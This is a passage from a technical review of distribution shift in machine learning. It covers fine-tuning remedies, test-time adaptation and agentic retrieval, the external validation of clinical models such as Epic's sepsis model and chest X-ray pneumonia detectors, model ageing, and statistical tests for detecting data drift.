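Their remedy is linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. In the example, probing finds the right multiplier and leaves no error for fine-tuning to correct. On the ten shifts, the two steps together gave about one point more ID accuracy and ten points more OOD accuracy than full fine-tuning alone. They also changed the features 10 to 100 times less.

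Linear probing isn't always safer than full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning did better when the pretrained features were poor or the shift was small, as on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set. In Yu and colleagues' tests with sketches as the hidden domain, full fine-tuning scored 77.1% and linear probing only 45.9%, evidently because the features learned from ImageNet's photographs didn't suit sketches.

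### Averaging the weights before and after

Another remedy lets fine-tuning finish and then undoes part of it. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) call theirs WiSE-FT. If θ₀ stands for the weights of a pretrained model such as CLIP and θ₁ for its weights after fine-tuning, the final model uses

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where α lies between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.20 that fine-tuning has raised to 0.30 becomes 0.25 when α is one half. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either of the originals. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would usually produce a useless one, but here the second network started from the first and has not moved far from it.

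Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on ImageNet, then averaged each model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Compared with earlier fine-tuning methods, averaging raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points on five shifted versions of ImageNet and by 1.6 points on ImageNet itself. On six other shifts, it gained 2 to 23 points. The best mixing proportion, α, varies, and finding it would take data from the target distribution, but they report that one half is usually close to the best. The method is therefore easier to use than most of those in DomainBed, whose settings are hard to choose without such data. But it requires a pretrained model that already works on the task, because averaging can only recover abilities the model had before fine-tuning.

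### Altered training images

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as cropped, flipped or recoloured images, with the same labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this as removing features, since a model trained on the same object in many colours is less likely to rely on colour. If the alterations happen to remove a shortcut that differs between domains, OOD accuracy should rise. In the cows and camels example, this would mean pasting each animal onto many backgrounds.

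Data augmentation requires the developer to know which changes leave the correct answer the same. Flipping a photograph of a cow is harmless, but flipping a road sign turns "keep left" into "keep right", and changing the colour of a tomato may remove the only evidence that it is ripe. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used no augmentation on the rotated digits because rotating the training images would have trained the models on the same kind of change that the test was meant to introduce.

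Augmentation works best against changes like those it imitates. Training with stylised pictures reduced errors on damaged images in the experiments described earlier, but training with altered brightness did not help on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. Dong and colleagues found that their models performed much worse when an input failed in use. Blurring the video lowered scores by 8 to 13 points, and removing it lowered them by 37 to 44. Randomly dropping an input during training reduced the loss from a missing input. Developers can prepare for a broken camera this way because the failure is easy to foresee and imitate.

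### Adaptation during use

Test-time adaptation changes the model after launch, using the unlabelled inputs it receives. A widely used method, Tent (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), relies on batch normalization, a step in many networks that takes a batch of inputs and rescales each feature by its average and spread. Tent calculates these from the new inputs instead of the training data. It then adjusts the rescaling to lower the entropy of the model's predictions,

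H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to answer y. Entropy is low when the model is confident. Tent reduced errors considerably on ImageNet-C, whose kinds of damage often change many features in the same way across all images.

A model might detect pedestrians by the sign of a feature that averages +1 for images with a pedestrian and −1 for images of empty roads. If fog lowers both averages by 3, to −2 and −4, the model classifies images of both kinds as empty roads. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the feature averages −3. Subtracting this average restores the values to +1 and −1, so the model works again without new labels.

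If every image in the batch shows a pedestrian, the average is −2 and subtracting it leaves 0, so the correction removes the pedestrian signal along with the effect of the fog. In a batch of one, the image's value is itself the average, so the result is 0 whatever the image shows. Lowering the entropy can make the predictions worse, because a model that gives the same answer to every input with full confidence has zero entropy. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) found failures of this sort in real networks when batches were small, mixed several kinds of shift or contained unequal numbers of each class. They identified batch normalization as a main cause. Class imbalance within a batch is common, since a car on a motorway may record thousands of images in a row without a pedestrian.

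Kim and colleagues found the same weakness in methods that adapt during training. They trained a network on handwritten digits from envelopes and tested it on MNIST, another collection of handwritten digits. Without adaptation, it scored 60.4%. DANN, another feature-matching method, raised this to 74.8% with 100 unlabelled MNIST images per digit but lowered it to 51.1% with ten. On Waterbirds, they tested nine established adaptation methods without group labels, using 56 unlabelled images that all came from one group. Five of the nine did worse than ordinary training.

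### Systems that can look things up

A model cannot learn who won yesterday's election by adjusting to unlabelled inputs. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that large pretrained models therefore need to work as agents, which can search for information, use tools or pass a case to a person.

Wang and colleagues define a "parameter coverage ceiling", the set of inputs that a model could be made to handle through practical changes to its weights. They claim that two kinds of input lie beyond it. Some need information that is neither in the model nor in the unlabelled data it receives, such as recent events or private documents. Others need exact calculation beyond what a network can do reliably, such as multiplying very long numbers. A system that can also use outside resources covers everything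 the model covers, and more if those resources supply what is missing. They acknowledge that this step is true by definition.

An agent in this sense must diagnose how an input differs from the training data, choose between several responses, use something outside the model, and check the result, trying again if necessary. At least one of the responses must be to change the model's parameters or prompt. An assistant that always searches before it answers does not qualify, because it neither chooses between responses nor checks the result.

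The paper reports no new experiments and relies on earlier studies in which retrieving documents reduced false statements, tools let smaller models beat larger ones at specialised calculations, and checking answers helped most on hard questions. These results support the separate parts but do not show that a system with all four abilities handles distribution shift better than a simpler one. Wang and colleagues do not claim that any existing system fully meets their definition. The argument about missing information is convincing without experiments, but the one about calculation is weaker because it rests partly on tests of language models from 2023.

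Wang and colleagues concede that gathering information can also introduce errors. A search may return a wrong or malicious document, and a mistake in one step can cause another in the next. Suppose 10% of questions concern recent events, and a fixed model gets all of these wrong but 90% of the rest right. Its overall accuracy is 81%. An agent that recognises 70% of the recent questions and finds the right answer to 90% of those gains 6.3 points. If it also searches needlessly on 10% of the other questions, and this makes 20% of its correct answers there wrong, it loses 1.6 points. Most of the benefit depends on recognising which questions need a search, and a model that is confidently wrong may give no sign that it needs one.

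### Matching the method to the shift

Ordinary training with careful tuning is a sensible starting point when the developer knows nothing about the shift. Among the general additions to it, averaging weights during training has the best record. The other methods help with particular shifts, and each requires the developer to know or assume something beforehand.

| Expected change | Methods that can help | What the developer needs in advance |
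|---|---|---|
| Familiar groups in new proportions | Group DRO with regularization, balanced groups, retraining the last layer | Labelled examples from every group, with the groups marked at least in a small set |
| A shortcut that weakens or reverses | The same group methods, or IRM | The groups affected, or environments in which the shortcut varies and a sound way to choose the model |
| A new style of image | Diverse pretraining, with linear probing before full fine-tuning or weight averaging after it | A pretrained model whose features already suit the new style |
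| Damaged or missing inputs | Augmentation | The likely kinds of damage, and which alterations leave the answer unchanged |
| A change that affects all inputs alike | Test-time adaptation | Large batches with a normal mix of answers |
| New facts | Retrieval and other tools | A reliable source, and a way to tell when the model needs it |

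## Performance of deployed models at new sites and over time

Most of the models discussed so far have been used only in research. Hospitals have used prediction models on real patients for years, and they keep records of those patients' outcomes. Medicine therefore has the best evidence from external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a place or period that played no part in building it. These studies usually report the AUC, the chance that a model gives a random patient who has the condition a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

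### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs resemble those of many other conditions. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use record software from Epic Systems. Epic offered its customers a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from the electronic record. It built the model from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although there was little independent evidence of its accuracy.

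Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Their data covered 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. The model produced a new score every 15 minutes, and a score of 6 or more counted as an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommends. The AUC was 0.63. The table, calculated from the study's totals, counts each hospitalization once.

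| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis prediction model missed 67% of sepsis cases, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalizations. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. (Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives 15, which does not fit these figures.) If staff rechecked patients at every alert to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would need 109 checks per case.

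An alert helps only if doctors have not already noticed the problem. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, of whom 183 had not received timely antibiotics (before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it). That is one for every 38 patients flagged, including those without sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation, 60% of the sepsis patients the model missed received timely antibiotics. By these figures, doctors treated about two-thirds of all sepsis cases in time, twice the share that the model flagged. The comparison favours the doctors somewhat, because they had three extra hours.

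Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the threshold was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It also said the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. The objection about tuning is harder to dismiss, because local tuning could have changed that ranking.

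Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. This is compatible with the Michigan result, since a model that ranks patients poorly could still save lives by drawing attention to sepsis. But the link alone does not show that the alerts caused the reduction.

### How much depends on the definition of sepsis

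In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap between the two AUCs to the definition of sepsis. He explained that Epic had counted all cases billed as sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals. It had also set the onset of sepsis as the time when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used official surveillance criteria, along with diagnosis codes that had to be backed by measured signs of inflammation and organ failure. Singh said that Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he did not consider its analysis wrong.

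The timing matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Once a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the score, a problem known as label leakage. If doctors ordered antibiotics for 75% of patients with sepsis and 15% of other patients, a program that flagged only the patients with antibiotic orders would have an AUC of (0.75 + 0.85)/2 = 0.80. That is within Epic's published range, but the program would give doctors no new information.

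Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of timing at the same hospital in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They changed only which of the model's predictions counted, using data from 77,582 hospitalizations.

| Predictions that counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
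| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test counted as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

The model and the hospital are the same in every row, so distribution shift cannot explain the differences. Epic's AUC was 0.13 to 0.20 higher than Michigan's, while the first two rows differ by 0.25. Timing could therefore account for the whole gap, but it may not, because none of the three rows uses Epic's own definition of onset. Finding out would require scoring Michigan's patients by that definition.

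The AUC of 0.47 is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, but this may partly reflect how long patients were scored. Kamran and colleagues gave each hospitalization the highest score it reached before the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, whereas the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours. Patients who are scored more times have more chances of a high score, so if the patients without sepsis were scored over a longer period, that alone would lower the AUC.

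### One definition at several hospitals

The accuracy of Epic's original sepsis model varied greatly between hospitals even when the definition of sepsis was the same. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) applied one definition to 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, and the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports on an earlier study in which the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

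The 2026 study mainly examined a second version of the model, which Epic released in 2022. This version addressed earlier criticisms of the method, and each health system fine-tuned it on data from its own past patients. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
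|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the analysis counted only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis, so it depends much less on their suspicions than the old version did. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. Without a blood count, the model also gives no reliable score in the first hour, and at Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the study.

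Emory's threshold would have been far too high for Michigan, where the model reached 60% sensitivity only at a score of 14, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's settings. The AUCs still differed by 0.10 after local fine-tuning, which suggests that some hospitals' patients are harder for any model to predict. Wong and colleagues found that the model performed better at hospitals where more sepsis began in the emergency department, and they cite earlier evidence that sepsis acquired in hospital is harder to predict. As in the comparison of wheat fields described earlier, poor performance at a new site may reflect a harder task as well as a shift.

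By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, according to Epic, but more than 100 organizations still used the original.

### Epic's other tools

A team at Northwell Health, a New York health system, pooled external validations of several Epic models. Their meta-analysis covers 22 studies with 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

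| What the model predicts | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Intensive care transfer or death on the ward | 0.79 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.76 |
| Unplanned readmission within 30 days | 0.70 |
| Sepsis | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 |

The averages were consistently lower than Epic's figures, and for the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models they fell below Epic's reported uncertainty ranges. Disputes about definitions are a weaker explanation for the readmission gap than for the sepsis gap, because a return to hospital is much easier to date than the onset of sepsis. Distribution shift or optimistic testing by the developer may therefore explain more of the readmission gap.

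The sepsis model's average AUC of 0.65 is a poor guide to its performance at any particular hospital, because the studies differed widely in their patients and methods. The Michigan results show that the choice of which predictions to include can by itself move an AUC from 0.87 to 0.47. Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models, and pointed to the 2026 results for the new sepsis model. That reply is fair for the current product, but it doesn't apply to hospitals that have kept the old one.

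### Sepsis Watch

By contrast, Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch seems to have kept its accuracy elsewhere. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* describes how its developers trained a neural network on hospital encounters from 2014 and 2015 and tested it on encounters from 2018. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the record showed at least two signs of inflammation, an order for a blood culture and at least one failing organ. In Duke's emergency department, the system updated each patient's risk every hour and checked every five minutes whether anyone met these criteria.

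In 2025, Valan and colleagues tested Sepsis Watch at Summa Health, a community health system that had no part in developing it. Their data covered 205,005 encounters in four emergency departments, according to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. Wong and colleagues cite this validation when they describe Epic's new version as generally less accurate than Sepsis Watch. The AUC of Epic's new version ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so Sepsis Watch evidently performed well at Summa.

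The comparison is indirect because the two models were evaluated on different patients, using different definitions of sepsis. All of Summa's patients were in emergency departments, where Epic's new model also seems to perform best. The result shows that a sepsis model can transfer from a university hospital to a community hospital, but not that it would work equally well on the wards.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's fingerprint

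Sepsis models use medical records, where local habits affect almost every entry. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether performance also varies between hospitals for models that use chest X-rays, which might seem less dependent on the hospital. They used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives the AUC on images not used in training.

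| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at a single hospital did clearly worse on each other's images than on their own. Chance could explain their drops in performance on the Indiana images, but only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, so each AUC there is uncertain by at least 0.07 in either direction.

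The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test images, although on each hospital's images alone it was no better than a network trained only there. This is because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. A rule based only on the hospital, labeling every Mount Sinai image as pneumonia and every NIH image as healthy, would correctly classify about 92% of the pneumonia cases and about 80% of the other images, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for a rule of this kind.

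A network can apply such a rule because X-rays contain clear signs of where they were taken. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, but could also identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty.

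Networks could also tell departments of the same hospital apart. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a mistake. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Training and testing a model at the hospital that will use it therefore doesn't remove the shortcut.

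The networks could therefore have used the hospital as a cue. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at the NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
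| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted its pneumonia label, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they were trained on. On images from Indiana they did no better, and probably somewhat worse. This is much stronger evidence than the comparison between hospitals, because the researchers controlled how strongly the hospital predicted the label, whereas the hospitals differed in several ways at once. Mount Sinai's images came mostly from patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and they were labeled as pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. As with sepsis, part of the gap between hospitals may come from differences in what counted as a case.

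Despite the cue, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, at 0.815, though there were too few cases to be sure of that ranking. The cue did make the test score of 0.931 misleading.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same problem in models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The models were accurate on images from the sources used in training but performed poorly on images from other sources. The researchers attributed this to differences in X-ray machines and in how patients were positioned.

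### Models that age

Accuracy can also change at a single institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two collections from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran until January 2022. The collections overlap by almost 11 months, so time may not be the only difference between them.

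The best-known figure on model ageing comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which reports "temporal model degradation in 91% of cases". The 128 cases paired each of four types of model (linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) with each of 32 data sets. The data sets covered delays at 4 outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, and the temperature and humidity in Basel.

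For each pair, the researchers simulated a large number of launches. They picked a random launch date t₀, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from dT days later. They then compared its mean squared error (MSE) at that age with its error at launch:

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

A value of 1 means no change, and 2 means that the squared error has doubled. Plotting this ratio against the model's age revealed several patterns:

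- In some pairs the error grew slowly, or hardly at all for years.
- In others it stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly. One neural network worked well for about a year before this happened, while a linear regression on the same data remained accurate.
- Sometimes the typical error changed little, but the gap between good and bad launches widened, so an average would have hidden the problem.
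- Some errors rose and fell with the seasons. A neural network trained on three months of weather had larger seasonal peaks than one trained on a full year.

Vela and colleagues found that some models failed when the data looked stable, while others kept working despite visible drift. These results support the claim that monitoring the data is not enough to tell which models will fail. Vela and colleagues go further and conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from data drift. But a fixed model's expected error stays the same as long as inputs and answers come from the same distribution. If its error grows consistently with age, that distribution must have changed, even if only in the relation between inputs and answers. The type of model then determines how much damage the change does. For example, a random forest averages values from its training data, so it cannot predict a share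 price far above those values.

The 91% figure comes from simulations on selected data sets, so it does not measure the proportion of deployed systems that deteriorate. Of the 32 data sets, 26 concerned flights or shares, which the same storms or market movements tend to disrupt together. All the models predicted numbers, so none resembled a language model or a network that reads X-rays. The study also excluded data with abrupt changes and models that performed poorly from the start, which could have raised or lowered the figure.

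The paper also gives no numerical cut-off for degradation, so the 91% may include small increases in error. The models started with an R² of 0.7 to 0.9, and the effect of a doubled error depends on where in that range a model started. If the variation in the target values stays the same, a model that started at 0.9 drops to 0.8 and may still be useful, but one that started at 0.7 drops to 0.4.

A longer test on medical text appears in *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*. The researchers trained language models to find neck fractures in radiology reports from 2017 and tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022, in overlapping windows of 90 days. Over those years the patients' ages, the share with fractures, and the length and vocabulary of the reports all changed. The measure was F1, which combines the share of a model's positive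 answers that are right (P) with the share of true cases it finds (S):

F1 = 2PS / (P + S)

After standard fine-tuning, the smaller version of Google's Gemma 3 averaged 0.615, with a standard deviation of 0.100 between windows. The larger version averaged 0.871, with a standard deviation of 0.062. A model's five-year average can therefore hide considerable variation between quarters. A training method that also used the radiologist's summary raised the smaller version's average to 0.750 and the larger version's to 0.893, and reduced the variation between windows for both.

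These figures fluctuate rather than decline steadily, and the models may not account for all of the variation. F1 also depends on prevalence. The diagnostic test described earlier has an F1 of 0.64 at 10% prevalence and 0.47 at 5%, so a change in how common fractures are could shift the models' F1 too. A 90-day window may also contain few fractures, which could make F1 noisy. The models were not in clinical use, so nobody acted on their predictions.

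### When a model changes the outcomes it predicts

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, its apparent accuracy can change even if the predictions stay the same. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis unless doctors intervene, and a model flags 60 of these and 90 of the others. If no doctor sees the alerts, the model's sensitivity is 60% and 40% of its alerts are correct.

Now suppose doctors see the alerts, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 30 of the 60 patients. The alerts for those 30 now look like false alarms. Only 70 patients develop sepsis, and 30 of them had an alert, so preventing sepsis lowers the model's measured sensitivity to 43% and the share of alerts that seem right to 20%. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* warns of such feedback, because Duke's Sepsis Watch may prompt treatment for patients who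 then do not develop sepsis. Retraining on these records could teach a model that patients who most need treatment are at low risk.

Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2026 study of Epic's new version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt both. Suppose a model flags 150 patients, including 60 of the 100 who have sepsis, and treatment prevents no cases. Suppose also that 20 of the 90 falsely flagged patients have organ trouble from another cause and receive cultures and antibiotics because of the alert. They now count as sepsis cases, so measured sensitivity rises from 60% to 80/120 = 67%, and the share of alerts that seem correct rises from 40% to 53%.

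Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They note that the rate of sepsis did not change significantly when the new version arrived, and that the new version replaced an older system whose alerts staff already received. Both facts are reassuring but not conclusive, since the two kinds of feedback can offset each other. If the alerts prevented 30 cases and created 20, the total would fall only from 100 to 90, but measured sensitivity would be 56% instead of 60%.

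In the 2021 study, Wong and colleagues reduced the problem by excluding hospitalizations in which the model's alerts could have reached staff. A hospital can also run a new model silently before launch, which gives a clean measure of accuracy but doesn't measure benefit. To measure benefit, it could show alerts for a random half of patients and compare the two groups' outcomes. Both designs become harder to use once staff depend on a model. The 2026 researchers would have preferred to run both versions of Epic's model silently side by side, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care.

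## Tests of methods that detect change in incoming data

A hospital can check a sepsis model because it eventually learns which patients had sepsis, but many users of models learn the correct answers late or never. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and nobody checks most of the labels that a photo service assigns. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, point out that some diagnoses take weeks or months and that continually paying experts to label images costs too much. But a model's inputs and outputs are available immediately, so a monitoring program can compare them with earlier ones and raise an alarm if they differ.

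### Comparing old and new data

A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between two sets of data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for one numerical feature at a time. Its statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

F_p(z) is the share of old values at or below z, and F_q(z) is the corresponding share of new values. Suppose a hospital compares the ages of 500 patients from a model's original test set with those of 500 recent patients.

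| Age | Old patients at or below this age | New patients at or below this age | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 26% | 6 points |
| 60 | 50% | 61% | 11 points |
| 80 | 90% | 93% | 3 points |

If no other age gives a larger gap, Z is 0.11. With n patients in each sample and no change in the distribution, Z exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time. For 500 patients per sample, that threshold is 0.086, so the test detects a change at Z = 0.11. For 100 patients per sample, the threshold is 0.19, and the test would not detect a change from the same gap.

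Images have thousands of pixels, so developers usually reduce each image to a few numbers before testing. They can then run a KS test on each number or compare all the numbers jointly. A common joint statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is large when items are more similar to others in their own sample than to items in the other sample.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a monitor tests 50 features every day at the 5% level. Even if nothing has changed, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the monitor produces 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day on average, or about 900 a year. If the features are independent, at least one false alarm occurs on 92% of days. Staff would probably soon stop investigating the alarms.

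The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 features, each test uses a level of 5%/50 = 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%. That still allows about 18 days a year with false alarms.

The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. In the age example, it raises the threshold from 0.086 to 0.123, so a gap of 0.11 no longer triggers an alarm. The hospital would need about 630 patients in each sample to detect that gap, compared with about 305 without the correction.

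A standard test of averages that detects a change 80% of the time at the 5% level will detect the same change only 31% of the time at the 0.1% level. Correcting for all 18,250 tests in a year would reduce this to about 3% on any one day. If the change lasts, the monitor has more chances to detect it, and the hospital can pool several days of data, but both delay the alarm.

### Simulated shifts in small images

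In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of reducing images to a few numbers before testing them for distribution shift. They used MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs. They added random noise to the test images, rotated, moved and enlarged them, and made adversarial changes. They also removed images of one class to create label shift, and combined several changes. They applied most changes at different strengths and to 10%, 50% or all of the images.

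The best method overall uses an existing classifier, so it needs no new model. It runs a KS test on the classifier's predicted probabilities for each class and applies the Bonferroni correction. The table shows the share of simulated shifts that three methods detected.

| What the test used | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
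| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| A network trained to tell old images from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

These averages depend on the mix of shifts the researchers chose. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones, and with 10,000 images it detected only 54% of the small ones. The removal of images of one class was especially hard to detect, with a detection rate of 7% for 100 images and 40% for 1,000.

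### The arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Kore and colleagues tested similar methods on a real change. They used 239,235 chest X-rays, taken between 2016 and 2020, from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and a model that recognised 14 findings in them. Their monitor combined the model's 14 outputs with 512 numbers from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images, and used MMD to compare 500 recent images with 500 older ones.

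The monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020, though with a delay, and the end of the first wave. The model's average AUC barely changed, so a hospital that tracked only this measure would have had no sign that its patients had changed.

The alarm alone does not show what changed. COVID-19 caused new patterns in the lungs, and patients with other illnesses stayed away from the hospital. Either change could have triggered the alarm. Kore and colleagues did not correct for repeated testing, so some of their alarms could also be due to chance.

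The stable AUC also does not show that the model performed well on the new disease. The model was scored against labels from a program that searched radiologists' reports for the 14 findings, and COVID-19 was not one of them. An average over 14 findings can hide a change in one of them. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, scores for individual findings changed more than the averages did.

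The researchers made other artificial changes by replacing part of a sample with patients from one group. With 4,000 images in each sample, the monitor detected the change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the sample. For patients over 65, it took 30%. For men, it took 40%, and with only 500 images the monitor did not detect even the largest change. A small hospital may need months to take 4,000 X-rays, so an alarm may come too late to be useful.

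Monitoring inputs can be useful even when staff label some cases every month. Suppose a hospital labels 90 men and 10 women each month to match the mix of its patients, and its model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women. The measured error is 9.2%. If the patients become 90% women, the true error rises to 18.8%, but the old sampling plan still gives about 9.2%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a change in the inputs should prompt a new sampling plan.

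### Harmless alarms and undetected harm

A test may detect a change that does not harm a model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one set of angles, then applied it to photographs from the opposite angles. Their test detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. The test also detected a difference between MNIST's original training and test sets, which most researchers treat as samples from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

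One reason such changes can be harmless is that many changes in a network's internal features do not affect its outputs. If an output depends only on the sum of two features, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves it the same. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used this fact to build an exact test. They changed the internal features of two chest X-ray networks only in ways that left every output, and therefore every diagnosis, the same. A monitor of the outputs raised no alarms, but a monitor of the features raised an alarm in all six trials.

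The researchers also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as by blurring them or changing the contrast. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. They then used each kind of signal to predict the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. Predictions based on the features were no more accurate than a simple average of the harm from other alterations. Using the average change in the model's probabilities cut the prediction error by more than half.

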